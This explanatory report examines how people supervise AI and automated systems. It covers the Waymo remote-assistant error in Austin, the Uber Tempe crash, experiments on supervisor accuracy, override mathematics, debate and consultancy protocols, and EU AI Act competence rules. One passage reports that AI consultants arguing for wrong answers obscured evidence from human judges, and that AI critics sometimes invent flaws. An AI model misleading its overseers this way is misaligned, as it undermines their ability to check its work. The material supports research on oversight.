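Waymo has about one assistant for every 43 vehicles, too few to watch every car. The assistants respond to requests and do not continuously monitor the fleet. With 70 assistants on duty at any time and over 400,000 rides a week, Waymo has less than two minutes of assistant time per ride. If a car does not recognise an error, someone other than an assistant has to catch it, such as a passenger, a police officer or a software engineer who reviews the recordings later.

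Staffing can also matter more than training. During a blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Evidently, too few remote assistants were available. California now requires companies to explain how they decide how many assistants they need, and to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds.

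### The school bus in Austin

The preliminary report of the NTSB, the federal safety board, shows how the assistant's wrong answer in Austin, Texas, came about on 12 January 2026:

1. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. It had its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The weather was clear and the road was dry.
2. An empty Waymo car was coming the other way on the undivided road. It was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
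3. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the westbound lane next to it.
4. The Waymo car sent a prompt to a remote assistant: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
5. Another vehicle passed the bus, this time in an eastbound lane.
6. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
7. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed.

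Six vehicles passed a bus that was picking up children. Markey's office asks whether the assistant held an American licence. The safety board has not said, but an assistant in Michigan probably had one, because only Waymo's overseas assistants work under the foreign licence policy. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing, so the licence should have covered that rule.

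Knowing the rule would not have been enough, because the assistant had to report what they could see, not decide whether the car was allowed to pass. The other five drivers presumably had licences too, and they passed the bus with a direct view of it. A licence shows that someone knew the rules on the day of the test, but it is weak evidence that they will notice a stop arm on a given day.

The board has not explained why the assistant answered "No". The assistant may have looked at the wrong vehicle, misread the picture or pressed the wrong button. Four vehicles had already passed the bus by then, so the assistant may have thought the bus was not stopping traffic. A slow connection probably doesn't explain the error, because the car was stationary and the stop arms stayed out throughout.

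The wording of the question may also have contributed. It asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so "No" could mean no to either one. Waymo could ask the two questions separately and let assistants answer "I can't tell". It could also keep the car stopped until an assistant confirms that the lights are off and the stop arms are folded, since waiting another 20 seconds does far less harm than driving past children who may be crossing.

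Even a very accurate assistant should not always overrule a car that has good reason to stop. Suppose the bus really has active signals in 90% of the cases where a car stops and sends this prompt, and assistants answer correctly 98% of the time. In 1,000 such cases, assistants would wrongly answer "No" for 18 of the 900 buses with active signals and correctly answer "No" for 98 of the other 100, so about one "No" in six would be wrong. These numbers are invented, but they show why the car should perhaps ask a second person before it moves.

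All seven companies in Markey's survey said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but the Austin car followed it, so this protection does not always work. A car may be able to reject advice to drive into a wall that its sensors detect, but it has less basis for rejecting an answer it requested because its software was uncertain.

Outsiders can't estimate how often assistants make mistakes from this incident because they don't know how many prompts about school buses the assistants answered. One wrong answer in 20 would be an error rate of 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 25%, while one in 10,000 would be a rate of 0.01%. Cameras on the buses also make it easier to record illegal passes, while nobody outside the company hears about an assistant who correctly kept a car waiting.

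We also don't know how many of the other school bus incidents involved a remote assistant. Waymo recalled its vehicles for a software update in December 2025, after Texas officials reported at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year (The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026)). If most of these passes happened without a request for assistance, better assistants would not have prevented them.

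The update did not solve the problem. Federal investigators added another Austin incident, from 25 March, to their investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. On 9 November 2026, the federal road safety regulator began reviewing whether the recall had fixed the defect in 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it was examining happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, Reuters reported in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

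As of early December 2026, the safety board appears not to have published a final report. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected one to take 12 to 24 months. The report would be most useful for judging credentials if it included the assistant's training and test results, what the assistant could see, and how many similar prompts other assistants had answered correctly.

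Assistants may also be good at parts of the job that do not involve catching errors. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, another assistant in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, according to the NTSB. The child reported minor injuries. Companies can teach and rehearse such a procedure, but it begins only after the harm has happened.

### The safety driver in Tempe

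A supervisor with a better view can still miss a hazard by not looking. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had trained the safety driver at the wheel for the job.

The safety board found in 2019 that the car had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash but never identified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver had been looking at a mobile phone until about a second before the impact. The board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

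The failure in Tempe differed from the one in Austin, where the assistant was asked a specific question and gave the wrong answer. Nothing prompted the Tempe driver to pay attention, and the car had usually driven safely without help. A short driving test would probably not have revealed the problem, because few people look at a phone with an examiner beside them. As in search experiments with rare targets, it was hard to stay alert when almost nothing went wrong.

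Uber had cameras inside its cars that could have shown whether its safety drivers were watching the road, but the board found that it rarely reviewed the recordings. A few months before the crash, it had also cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, which removed a colleague who might have noticed the phone. Reviewing such recordings regularly could do more than a stricter entry requirement, because it shows what supervisors do on an ordinary shift.

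California's 2026 rules require safety drivers to actively monitor the vehicle or otherwise stay aware of the road and the system. Companies that use remote drivers must explain how they will reduce fatigue and the errors it causes. The rules do not require a similar fatigue assessment for remote assistants.

### Do licensed pilots notice more faults?

Williams used a simulated drone to compare 16 people who held at least a private pilot's certificate with 16 who had no flying experience. The pilots had 73 to 3,000 hours in crewed aircraft. None of the 32 participants had worked with drones.

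Each person supervised a flight of about 40 minutes. For half of them, the drone followed its route automatically, while the others entered heading and altitude changes by mouse. The engine or the heading control failed four times in total. When a reading strayed too far from normal, its numbers turned red, and half the participants also heard an alarm and engine noise. All participants had to press a recovery button when a failure occurred and report other aircraft that came within five miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically.

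The heading failure is the most relevant to supervision because the drone began to drift before any warning appeared. An alert supervisor could notice that the drone was off its intended heading and respond before the difference reached ten degrees.

| | Pilots | Non-pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Responded to a heading failure before the warning | 3 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Failed to report a nearby aircraft | 1 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
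| Reported an aircraft outside the limits | 1 of 16 | 2 of 16 |

All three early responses came from the eight pilots who had no sound. The difference between this group and the other three groups was statistically significant (p = 0.019), but that calculation is unreliable with so few early responses. An exact test comparing all the pilots with all the non-pilots gives a p-value of about 0.23, so the pilots' advantage could easily be due to chance.

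Counting early responses may also understate how many people noticed the drift. Some participants in both groups moved the cursor to the recovery button but waited for the warning before pressing it. A test that recorded only button presses would not have shown that they had already detected the fault.

The alarm seems to have made some pilots wait, since none of the eight who had sound responded early to a heading failure. Sound did help with engine failures. A quarter of the participants without it failed to respond within five seconds, compared with none of those with it. Pilots did no better than non-pilots on these failures, so a clear alarm helped more than a pilot's certificate did.

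Pilots had a clearer advantage in controlling the drone. It began the flight with its heading about three degrees off course. In the group that entered headings by mouse, all the pilots corrected this, but several non-pilots did nothing. The pilots also stayed closer to the planned route. An examiner who tested only flying would conclude that the certificate made a large difference, although it made little difference to noticing aircraft or responding to engine failures.

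Doing one part of the job carefully can cause a supervisor to miss a problem elsewhere, and this may have happened to one pilot. The pilot who failed to report a nearby aircraft had zoomed the map in to one mile to follow the route more precisely, so the other aircraft was not visible. The non-pilot who missed one had it on the screen but seemed to be looking elsewhere.

Williams could not tell whether any advantage came from flight training or from the kind of person who becomes a pilot. The flight was short and contained four failures, far more than a drone crew would normally expect. In real work, the pilots' habit of scanning their instruments might matter more after several uneventful hours, or it might fade as other people's attention does.

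### What studies of remote driving measure

Research on remote driving has concentrated on vehicle control. In *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025), safety drivers rode on board to intervene when a remote driver made a mistake, and they did so significantly more often when the remote driver had less than 200 kilometres of experience. Harsh braking and sudden acceleration were among the most common problems.

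The result supports requiring a minimum amount of supervised practice for remote drivers. Germany and California both require remote drivers to have held an ordinary licence for three years, but holding one does not teach someone to brake smoothly through a video link. The fall in interventions may slightly overstate the improvement, because safety drivers may also have stepped in less readily as they came to trust the remote drivers.

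The same arrangement could measure supervision, because the safety driver was checking another driver's work. If the researchers had reviewed the recordings for mistakes the safety drivers missed, they could have estimated a detection rate.

Training for a particular place may also help. *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025) compares ten remote drivers who had no training for a defined operating area with others who had been trained for it. The measures are abnormal driving and serious safety problems, which again reflect the remote drivers' own errors rather than their ability to notice errors by a machine.

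Remote assistants would be easier to test than any of these drivers, because much of their work consists of answering short questions about recorded images. A company could mix prompts with known answers in with the real ones, without connecting the test answers to a moving car. If an assistant answered 300 independent test prompts without a mistake, the company could be 95% confident that the assistant's error rate on such prompts was below about 1%. At ten seconds each, the 300 prompts would take 50 minutes. They would need to include buses with active signals as well as easy cases, and spreading them over several months would show whether the assistant stayed careful over that time.

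## When a less accurate supervisor still reduces errors

A supervisor can be wrong more often than an AI agent and still reduce its errors, much as a proofreader can correct the spelling in a book they could not have written. But supervisors also replace right answers with wrong ones, and they have more chances to do so as agents improve and leave fewer errors to correct.

### The override condition

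Suppose an agent is wrong with probability p. When an output is wrong, the supervisor catches and corrects it with probability d. When an output is right, the supervisor replaces it with a wrong one with probability f. The errors that remain are those the supervisor leaves in place and those the supervisor introduces:

errors after review = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f

Without review, the error rate is p. Review therefore reduces errors only if

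pd > (1 − p)f

To reduce errors, a supervisor has to correct more outputs than they spoil. If the agent is wrong 10% of the time, there are nine correct outputs for every wrong one, so d (the share of wrong outputs the supervisor corrects) must be more than nine times f (the share of correct outputs they spoil). If the agent is wrong 2% of the time, d must be more than 49 times f, so a supervisor who corrects half the errors can spoil only about 1% of the correct outputs.

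The condition also gives a break-even error rate, f/(d + f). If the agent is wrong less often than this, it would be better to leave its work alone. The break-even rates for people in some of the earlier experiments are quite high:

| People | Errors caught (d) | Correct outputs rejected (f) | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of a web agent with the standard display (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | 54% | 8% | 13% |
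| Experts checking AI assessments of teaching videos (*EduPanel*) | 44% | 10% | 19% |
| Python programmers (Kaufman and Murali) | 49% | 26% | 35% |
| People shown AI advice (*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*) | 39% | 28% | 42% |

These rates assume that people replace every output they reject and correct every error they catch. But people do not always correct the errors they notice. The experts in *EduPanel* changed only 21% of their own ratings when the AI's assessment contained a planted error, compared with 17% when it was correct.

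### Overriding only on strong evidence

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 98% of them right. Its supervisor would get 80% right, regardless of whether the agent is right:

| | Supervisor right | Supervisor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent right | 784 | 196 |
| Agent wrong | 16 | 4 |

The supervisor and the agent disagree about 212 decisions, and the agent is right about 196 of them. A supervisor who overrides the agent whenever they disagree corrects 16 errors and introduces 196, so errors rise from 20 to 200. This is the same as ignoring the agent, so accuracy falls to the supervisor's own 80%. A less accurate supervisor can reduce errors only by accepting the agent's decision in some disagreements.

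The supervisor should override the agent only on evidence more than 49 times as likely to appear when the agent is wrong as when it is right, because weaker evidence still leaves the agent more likely to be right. Under the signal detection model, this supervisor has a d′ of about 1.7 and does best by overriding only about two decisions in 1,000. That reduces errors from 20 to about 19.4, which would rarely justify the supervisor's salary.

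The supervisor can do much better if some errors leave clear evidence, such as an invoice whose items do not add up to the total. A supervisor who intervenes only in such cases might correct 30% of the errors and spoil one correct output in 1,000. That would remove six errors and introduce about one, leaving about 15 instead of 20.

Good supervisors of a very accurate agent may seem passive. Nina Kottler, the chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told Knowable Magazine that if radiologists accept 99 out of 100 results from an AI that is 95% accurate, her team talks to them. The concern is reasonable, because such a radiologist corrects at most one of the AI's five errors. But if that one override is right, the radiologist still reduces the errors from five to four. A colleague who overrides five correct results has a 95% acceptance rate, which matches the AI's accuracy,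 but doubles the errors to ten.

### Costs and second checks

With M and F for the harm from a missed error and a spoiled output, as before, and c for the cost of reviewing one output, review is worthwhile if

pdM > (1 − p)fF + c

Suppose the agent is wrong 2% of the time, and the supervisor corrects half the errors but spoils 5% of the correct outputs. Among 1,000 outputs, the supervisor corrects 10 and spoils 49. If a missed error and a spoiled output are equally harmful, the review makes things worse. If a missed error is ten times as harmful, the 10 corrections prevent as much harm as 100 spoiled outputs would cause. Subtracting the 49 that the supervisor spoils leaves a benefit equal to the harm from 51 spoiled outputs, so the review is worthwhile if checking all 1,000 outputs costs less than that.

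A false alarm does much less harm if it leads to a second check than if it replaces the agent's decision. The supervisor who is right 80% of the time would send 212 of the 1,000 decisions to a second person. Suppose that person corrects 90% of the errors they receive and wrongly changes 2% of the correct decisions. They would correct about 14 errors and introduce about four, reducing the total from 20 to about 10, whereas the supervisor would have greatly increased the total by overriding the agent.

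At ten minutes each, the 212 extra checks take about 35 hours, or almost three and a half hours for each error avoided. That may be worthwhile for medical scans but not for typing errors in an internal memo. The calculation assumes that the second person does not tend to make the same mistakes as the first.

### Why overlapping mistakes matter

A supervisor can correct an agent's error only if they don't make the same mistake. Suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and the supervisor in 800. The number of errors the supervisor could correct depends on how far their mistakes overlap:

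| Overlap | AI errors the supervisor gets right | Correct AI answers the supervisor gets wrong | Accuracy if someone always picked the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 of 100 | 200 of 900 | 100% |
| As expected by chance | 80 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 98% |
| Complete | 0 of 100 | 100 of 900 | 90% |

The supervisor is 80% accurate in every row, so a test of the supervisor alone could not distinguish between the rows. An examiner would need to measure the supervisor's accuracy on cases the AI gets wrong.

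The radiologist Curtis Langlotz gave Knowable Magazine the example of an AI that finds 95% of lung nodules while radiologists find 90%. He expects radiologists to find some of the 5% that the AI misses, because human and machine intelligence are different. If their misses were unrelated, radiologists would find 90% of the nodules the AI missed, and the two together would find 99.5%. The real figure would probably be lower, because a faint nodule is hard for both to detect.

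*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured how much errors overlapped on 3,957 questions from eight datasets, including questions on checking facts, spotting deception and judging whether an agent's plan was unsafe. On a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), the overlap was 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between two models, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. People were therefore more likely than a second model to be right where the first was wrong, although they were no more accurate overall.

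### When checking is easier than doing

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes most people a long time, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 × 97 is right. Someone who would almost never solve such problems could catch nearly every error in an agent's answers and reject almost no correct ones. For these tasks, how accurately a supervisor does the work is a poor predictor of d or f.

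Many tasks are only partly like this. A developer who could not have found the cause of a bug can still run the program and see that the bug is gone. But confirming that the repair has not broken something else is much harder, as the experiments with silent defects showed.

Checking can also take as much work as doing the task, such as when a radiologist has to make sure that an AI has not missed anything. In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), radiologists took about 4% longer, or about seven seconds per patient, when chest X-rays came with AI predictions.

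### Radiologists with an AI that beats most of them

The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues is one of the best tests of whether less accurate experts can improve on an AI. It also supplied the data for the analysis of 140 radiologists described earlier. The full experiment had 227 professional radiologists and varied whether they saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. Five experienced chest specialists set the standard for judging the answers.

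The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its area under the curve was 0.85, and the researchers calculated that ideally combining its predictions with a radiologist's would raise this to 0.88. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the AI lacked. Seeing the clinical history also reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

Yet seeing the AI's predictions did not improve their average accuracy, even though it moved their estimates about 18% closer to those predictions. Their accuracy improved when the AI was confident that a problem was absent, but fell when the AI was uncertain.

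The researchers identified two mistakes that could explain this. Radiologists gave too little weight to the AI's predictions compared with their own impressions. They also treated those predictions as separate evidence, even though they were based on the same X-ray. Suppose half of all patients have a problem, and the radiologist and the AI both estimate a 70% probability from the same shadow on an X-ray. The combined probability would be about 84% if they had used separate evidence, but it stays at 70% because both estimates come from the same shadow.

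Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that people could learn to reason better about such probabilities, though he called this hard. Developers could also train AI tools to focus on information that people don't already use. Such a tool might be less accurate alone but more useful to a radiologist.

### Giving people the cases where the AI is unsure

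An agent's error rate varies from case to case. An agent that is wrong 2% of the time overall might be wrong 30% of the time when its confidence is low. In those cases, a supervisor helps if d is more than about 2.3 times f, compared with 49 times at a 2% error rate. A company could therefore let the agent decide the high-confidence cases and give the rest to people.

In the latest version of the radiology study, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) calculated how a hospital should divide X-rays that might show a cloudy area in the lungs. They assumed that a radiologist's reading costs $10 and the AI's costs nothing. They estimated from the radiologists' recommendations that a false alarm does half as much harm as a missed problem.

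If a missed problem costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If it costs much more, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. Compared with having radiologists read everything unaided, the most accurate division of cases would reduce the harm from wrong decisions and save $4.90 per case in radiologists' time. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, it would be better for them to work with the AI on many more cases.

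This was a calculation from experimental data rather than a hospital trial, and it considered one problem at a time. The AI dated from 2019 and was much older than current systems. Still, the results are evidence against requiring a radiologist to review every AI result, an arrangement that many credentials for supervisors assume.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) found that dividing cases between people and an AI also works for checking facts. Online workers and an AI judged 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini had written. The AI judged 87.7% of them correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of the workers. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the workers were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using the workers' answers for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose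 the confidence threshold using the same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, went further by predicting the best division of cases from one group of online participants and then testing it on another. The participants judged whether statements were true, with or without an estimate from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024:

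| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People decide everything with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| The AI decides when confident, and people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI decides when confident, and people decide the rest with its estimate | 74.9% |

People who made every decision did worse than the AI alone, even when they saw its estimate. They still improved the results when they handled only the uncertain cases and the AI handled the rest. With the cases divided this way, showing people the AI's estimate made almost no difference.

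The participants relied too little on the AI mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. When they said a statement was definitely false, it was true 29% of the time. In the radiology experiment, by contrast, the radiologists' main problem was that they gave too little weight to the AI's predictions. A course that taught people only to trust the AI more would have suited the radiologists better than the fact-checkers.

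The advantage of using people shrinks as the AI improves. In an August 2026 update, Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, which judged 86.4% of the statements correctly. Under the best division, people still handled 13.9% of cases, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but the gain over leaving everything to the AI became negligible. The real room for improvement may be even smaller, because when the researchers examined 20 of the newer model's apparent errors, the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them.

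### What happens on average

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which people alone were right 55% of the time, people with AI 69% and the AI alone 73%. An employer who compared only people with and without AI would see a gain of 14 percentage points and not notice that the AI was more accurate without them.

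In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together typically did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. We would expect this if people don't know which of their disagreements with the AI to drop. However, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that most of the experiments used AI systems that sorted cases into categories and predated today's language models. Results also varied widely. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that when only studies from 2022 and 2023 are counted, people and AI together showed no overall gain or loss compared with whichever was better alone.

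Newer experiments give a similar average. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find 420 papers on generative AI and combine their results. People with AI did about half a standard deviation better than people alone (0.53), but about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The 2024 figure for the second comparison, −0.23, lies within this interval, so there is no clear evidence that combinations of people and AI have become worse.

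People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of the work, which fits the results from dividing up cases. But only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, and the researchers did not establish that dividing the work caused the improvement. Most experiments tested people using AI as an assistant, so the averages don't measure how well a supervisor would do by intervening only on strong evidence.

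### Can AI assistance make supervisors better?

If supervisors miss errors because the work is too difficult, another AI might help by suggesting answers or pointing out flaws. Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help with 416 online raters. One group saw three possible answers from Sonnet with short reasons. Another worked through the question in smaller steps with Gemini, which filled in most of the answers. The researchers took the most common answer of three raters and compared it with the model's own answer:

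| Model and help | Model errors that raters got right | Correct model answers that raters got wrong | Raters' accuracy | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, no help | 36.7% | 23.7% | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Sonnet, three possible answers | 20.6% | 16.4% | 61.7% | 65.3% |
| Gemini, no help | 36.2% | 22.4% | 62.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini, smaller steps | 21.8% | 10.9% | 64.5% | 63.4% |

Some of these percentages are calculated from others that the researchers report. Both kinds of help made raters less likely to correct Gemini's errors. But the smaller steps halved how often raters were wrong when Gemini was right, so these raters' answers were slightly more accurate than Gemini's. A supervisor can therefore catch fewer errors and still leave fewer errors overall. The gain was only about one percentage point, and differences between the groups of raters may explain part of it.

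This trade could be dangerous if the missed errors are the most harmful ones. Without help, raters recognised 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans for an agent. That share fell to 81.2% with the three possible answers and 84.9% with the smaller steps, although raters did better on safe plans.

Choosing perfectly between Sonnet's answers and those of the unaided raters would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. The researchers tried to get close to this with rules based on how confident the people and models were. Even after they picked the best rule for each of 260 combinations of tasks and methods, the average result was 0.3 percentage points below whichever of the two was more accurate alone. They had deliberately chosen tasks that are hard for models, so people should add less on tasks where the AI is nearly always right.

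Showing people evidence may work better than showing them the AI's conclusions. Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of help on the sentences where their AI was unsure. Search results and quotations from web pages raised workers' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right, without lowering it when the AI was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict made workers more likely to repeat its errors. When workers had the quotations, dividing the sentences between them and the AI raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

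By a later round, the workers had gained practice and had become much better at doing the task without help, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate. Help that suits beginners may therefore make experienced supervisors less accurate.

In a method called debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides between them. In consultancy, a single AI argues for one answer and responds to the judge's questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges in earlier experiments were less accurate with consultancy than with debate when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Human judges often went wrong because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. This is worrying for supervisors who have only the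 agent's own explanation of its work.

Debate does not help every judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that human judges improved, while results for AI judges were mixed. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not statistically significant. Jain and colleagues tried a single exchange of arguments, which did not help their workers either.

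An AI critic can also point out flaws in another AI's work. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that such critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but that critics sometimes invent problems. If the agent is very accurate, acting on even a few invented problems can cancel out the benefit. Suppose the agent is wrong 2% of the time and a critic raises the share of errors the supervisor corrects from 50% to 70%. In every 1,000 outputs, the supervisor then corrects four more errors, so the critic helps only if it leads the supervisor to spoil fewer than four more correct outputs.

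## What competence to require when the system is better than its supervisor

A supervisor who is less accurate than an agent can still reduce its errors, but only by overriding it rarely and for good reason. A law that mandates oversight therefore needs to require more than general ability. The European Union's AI Act leaves most of the details to employers.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act's main oversight rules cover high-risk AI, which includes systems used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

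Providers, the companies that develop the systems, have a different duty. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, they must enable overseers to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar

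These rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as education and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

The amendment also weakened a duty that already applies to all AI systems, including coding agents. From February 2025, providers and deployers had to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff (original wording reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 4 AI literacy*). Since 27 July 2026, they have only had to take measures to support its development, and do not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Lawmakers cited the burden on small companies among their reasons.

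The requirement of "necessary competence" remains for high-risk systems. The amendment lets the European Commission limit some of the Act's requirements for regulated products, including Article 14, if other product laws protect people equally well. Article 26 is not one of those requirements, so employers would still have to choose competent overseers.

None of these provisions defines competence by results. Like California's rules for remote assistants, they set no minimum detection rate, maximum false alarm rate or test. An employer could send its staff on a course and still not know how many errors they miss.

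Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act requires the provider to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, but the bias arises in the deployer's workplace, where the provider does not control the workload. It would also be hard to prove in court that bias caused a particular decision, because the correct decision is often unclear. They suggest that the technical standards for the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI.

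Awareness is a weak requirement. In a study by Bahner and colleagues, most of the students who were only warned about the aid still missed its first failure.

### Matching the system's own skill

The most demanding standard would require supervisors to be as good at the task as the system is. They could then redo any output and would not have to trust the system's account of its work. They could also take over if the system failed.

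Few people would qualify if supervisors had to be more accurate than the system. The AI in the radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so a hospital with this standard would have to reject almost four in five. In other fields, the standard might exclude everyone. The World Economic Forum article reports that experts with doctorates answer about 65% of questions correctly on GPQA, a test of advanced science, compared with roughly 94% for the leading AI model in 2026. The standard would also rise each time the system improved, even if the job stayed the same.

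It is still reasonable to require a minimum level of unaided skill. Radiologists who were more accurate without AI were also more accurate with it, and a supervisor who can't do the work at all can't take over. The minimum should depend on what the supervisor may have to do. A pilot, for example, needs to be able to land the aircraft, but not to hold an altitude as precisely as the autopilot.

### Holding the ordinary professional licence

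A regulator could instead require the licence that people already need to do the work themselves, such as a medical licence for supervising diagnostic AI. This would cost little because the examinations and disciplinary bodies already exist. A licence also covers far more situations than a short test, which helps when an agent makes a mistake that nobody expected.

There is some evidence that professional training helps people resist wrong advice. In the experiment by Kücking and colleagues, certified wound care staff accepted the AI's wrong recommendations less often, but still did so 29% of the time. A licence may also have been issued decades before the system its holder supervises was built, and most people in software development have no licence.

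Aviation partly addresses the problem of credentials going out of date. Airline pilots hold a general licence and must also qualify on each type of large aircraft they fly. Hospitals similarly grant privileges for particular procedures. Supervisors could likewise be required to hold a professional licence before taking a test on a specific AI system.

### Catching seeded errors at a set rate

A test on a specific system could require candidates to catch a set share of seeded errors without raising too many false alarms. Of the five standards, only this one directly measures how well an individual catches errors.

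The permitted false alarm rate has to depend on how often the system is wrong. Suppose a supervisor corrects 60% of errors, and every false alarm replaces a correct output with an equally harmful wrong one. The override condition explained earlier then gives these limits:

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Highest useful false alarm rate | Correct outputs to review without a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
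| 10% | 6.7% | 44 |
| 5% | 3.2% | 94 |
| 2% | 1.2% | 244 |
| 0.2% | 0.12% | About 2,500 |

The last column gives the number needed to be 95% confident that the candidate's false alarm rate is below the limit. For a very accurate system, proving that a supervisor does little harm takes far more work than proving that they catch errors. A company could relax the limit by sending disputed outputs to a second person instead of letting the supervisor change them.

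A more basic difficulty is that examiners can only seed errors they have thought of. A candidate might learn to spot wrong totals and missing refunds, pass the test, and then miss a kind of error no examiner had imagined. In Bahner's experiment, students improved only at catching the kind of failure they had practised with.

Examiners can reduce this problem by including errors the system has made and keeping the types of error secret. They can also insert some errors during normal work, as airports do. These errors would still be an imperfect sample of future ones, but a written examination on AI governance includes none.

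### Knowing when to stop or escalate

Some supervisors could never check the system's work. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin gives the example of an AI that finds tumours from patterns of pixels that no person can see. A doctor can't confirm such a finding by looking harder, but can know that the AI was never tested on children, notice that the patient is a child, and refer the case to someone else.

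This standard would require supervisors to know the system's limits, recognise when it is outside them, and stop it or ask for help. It fits most of what Article 14 requires providers to make possible. Supervisors can still meet it as systems improve, because they don't have to outperform the AI.

Its weakness is that many errors occur well inside the system's limits and without warning. The agent in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues was doing simple Python tasks when it ignored refunds, and its code passed every automatic check. A supervisor who waited for a sign of trouble would have approved the code.

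People who know that a system can fail may still rely on it. Htin describes a 2016 experiment in which participants followed a robot during a simulated fire instead of using a marked exit, even though the robot had malfunctioned earlier.

Both problems are reasons to test what people do instead of what they know. An examiner could mix ordinary situations with ones in which the candidate should stop the system, and count how often candidates stop it in each. Htin argues that employers should train people for system failures and notes that US railway rules already require training on the limits of automated train control. A company would need other checks for silent errors, whatever its supervisors know.

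### Certifying the whole arrangement

The fifth option is to certify the people, software, workload and authority together. A supervisor who catches 60% of errors at 20 decisions an hour may catch far fewer at 100, but a personal certificate would be valid at either rate.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) places most of the responsibility for good oversight on companies. It recommends that developers build in pauses and displays that help people follow what an agent is doing, and that employers rotate staff, teach them to recognise fatigue, and preserve their skill at the work itself. Htin describes a similar pause, in which a judge has to enter their reasoning before seeing an AI's risk score.

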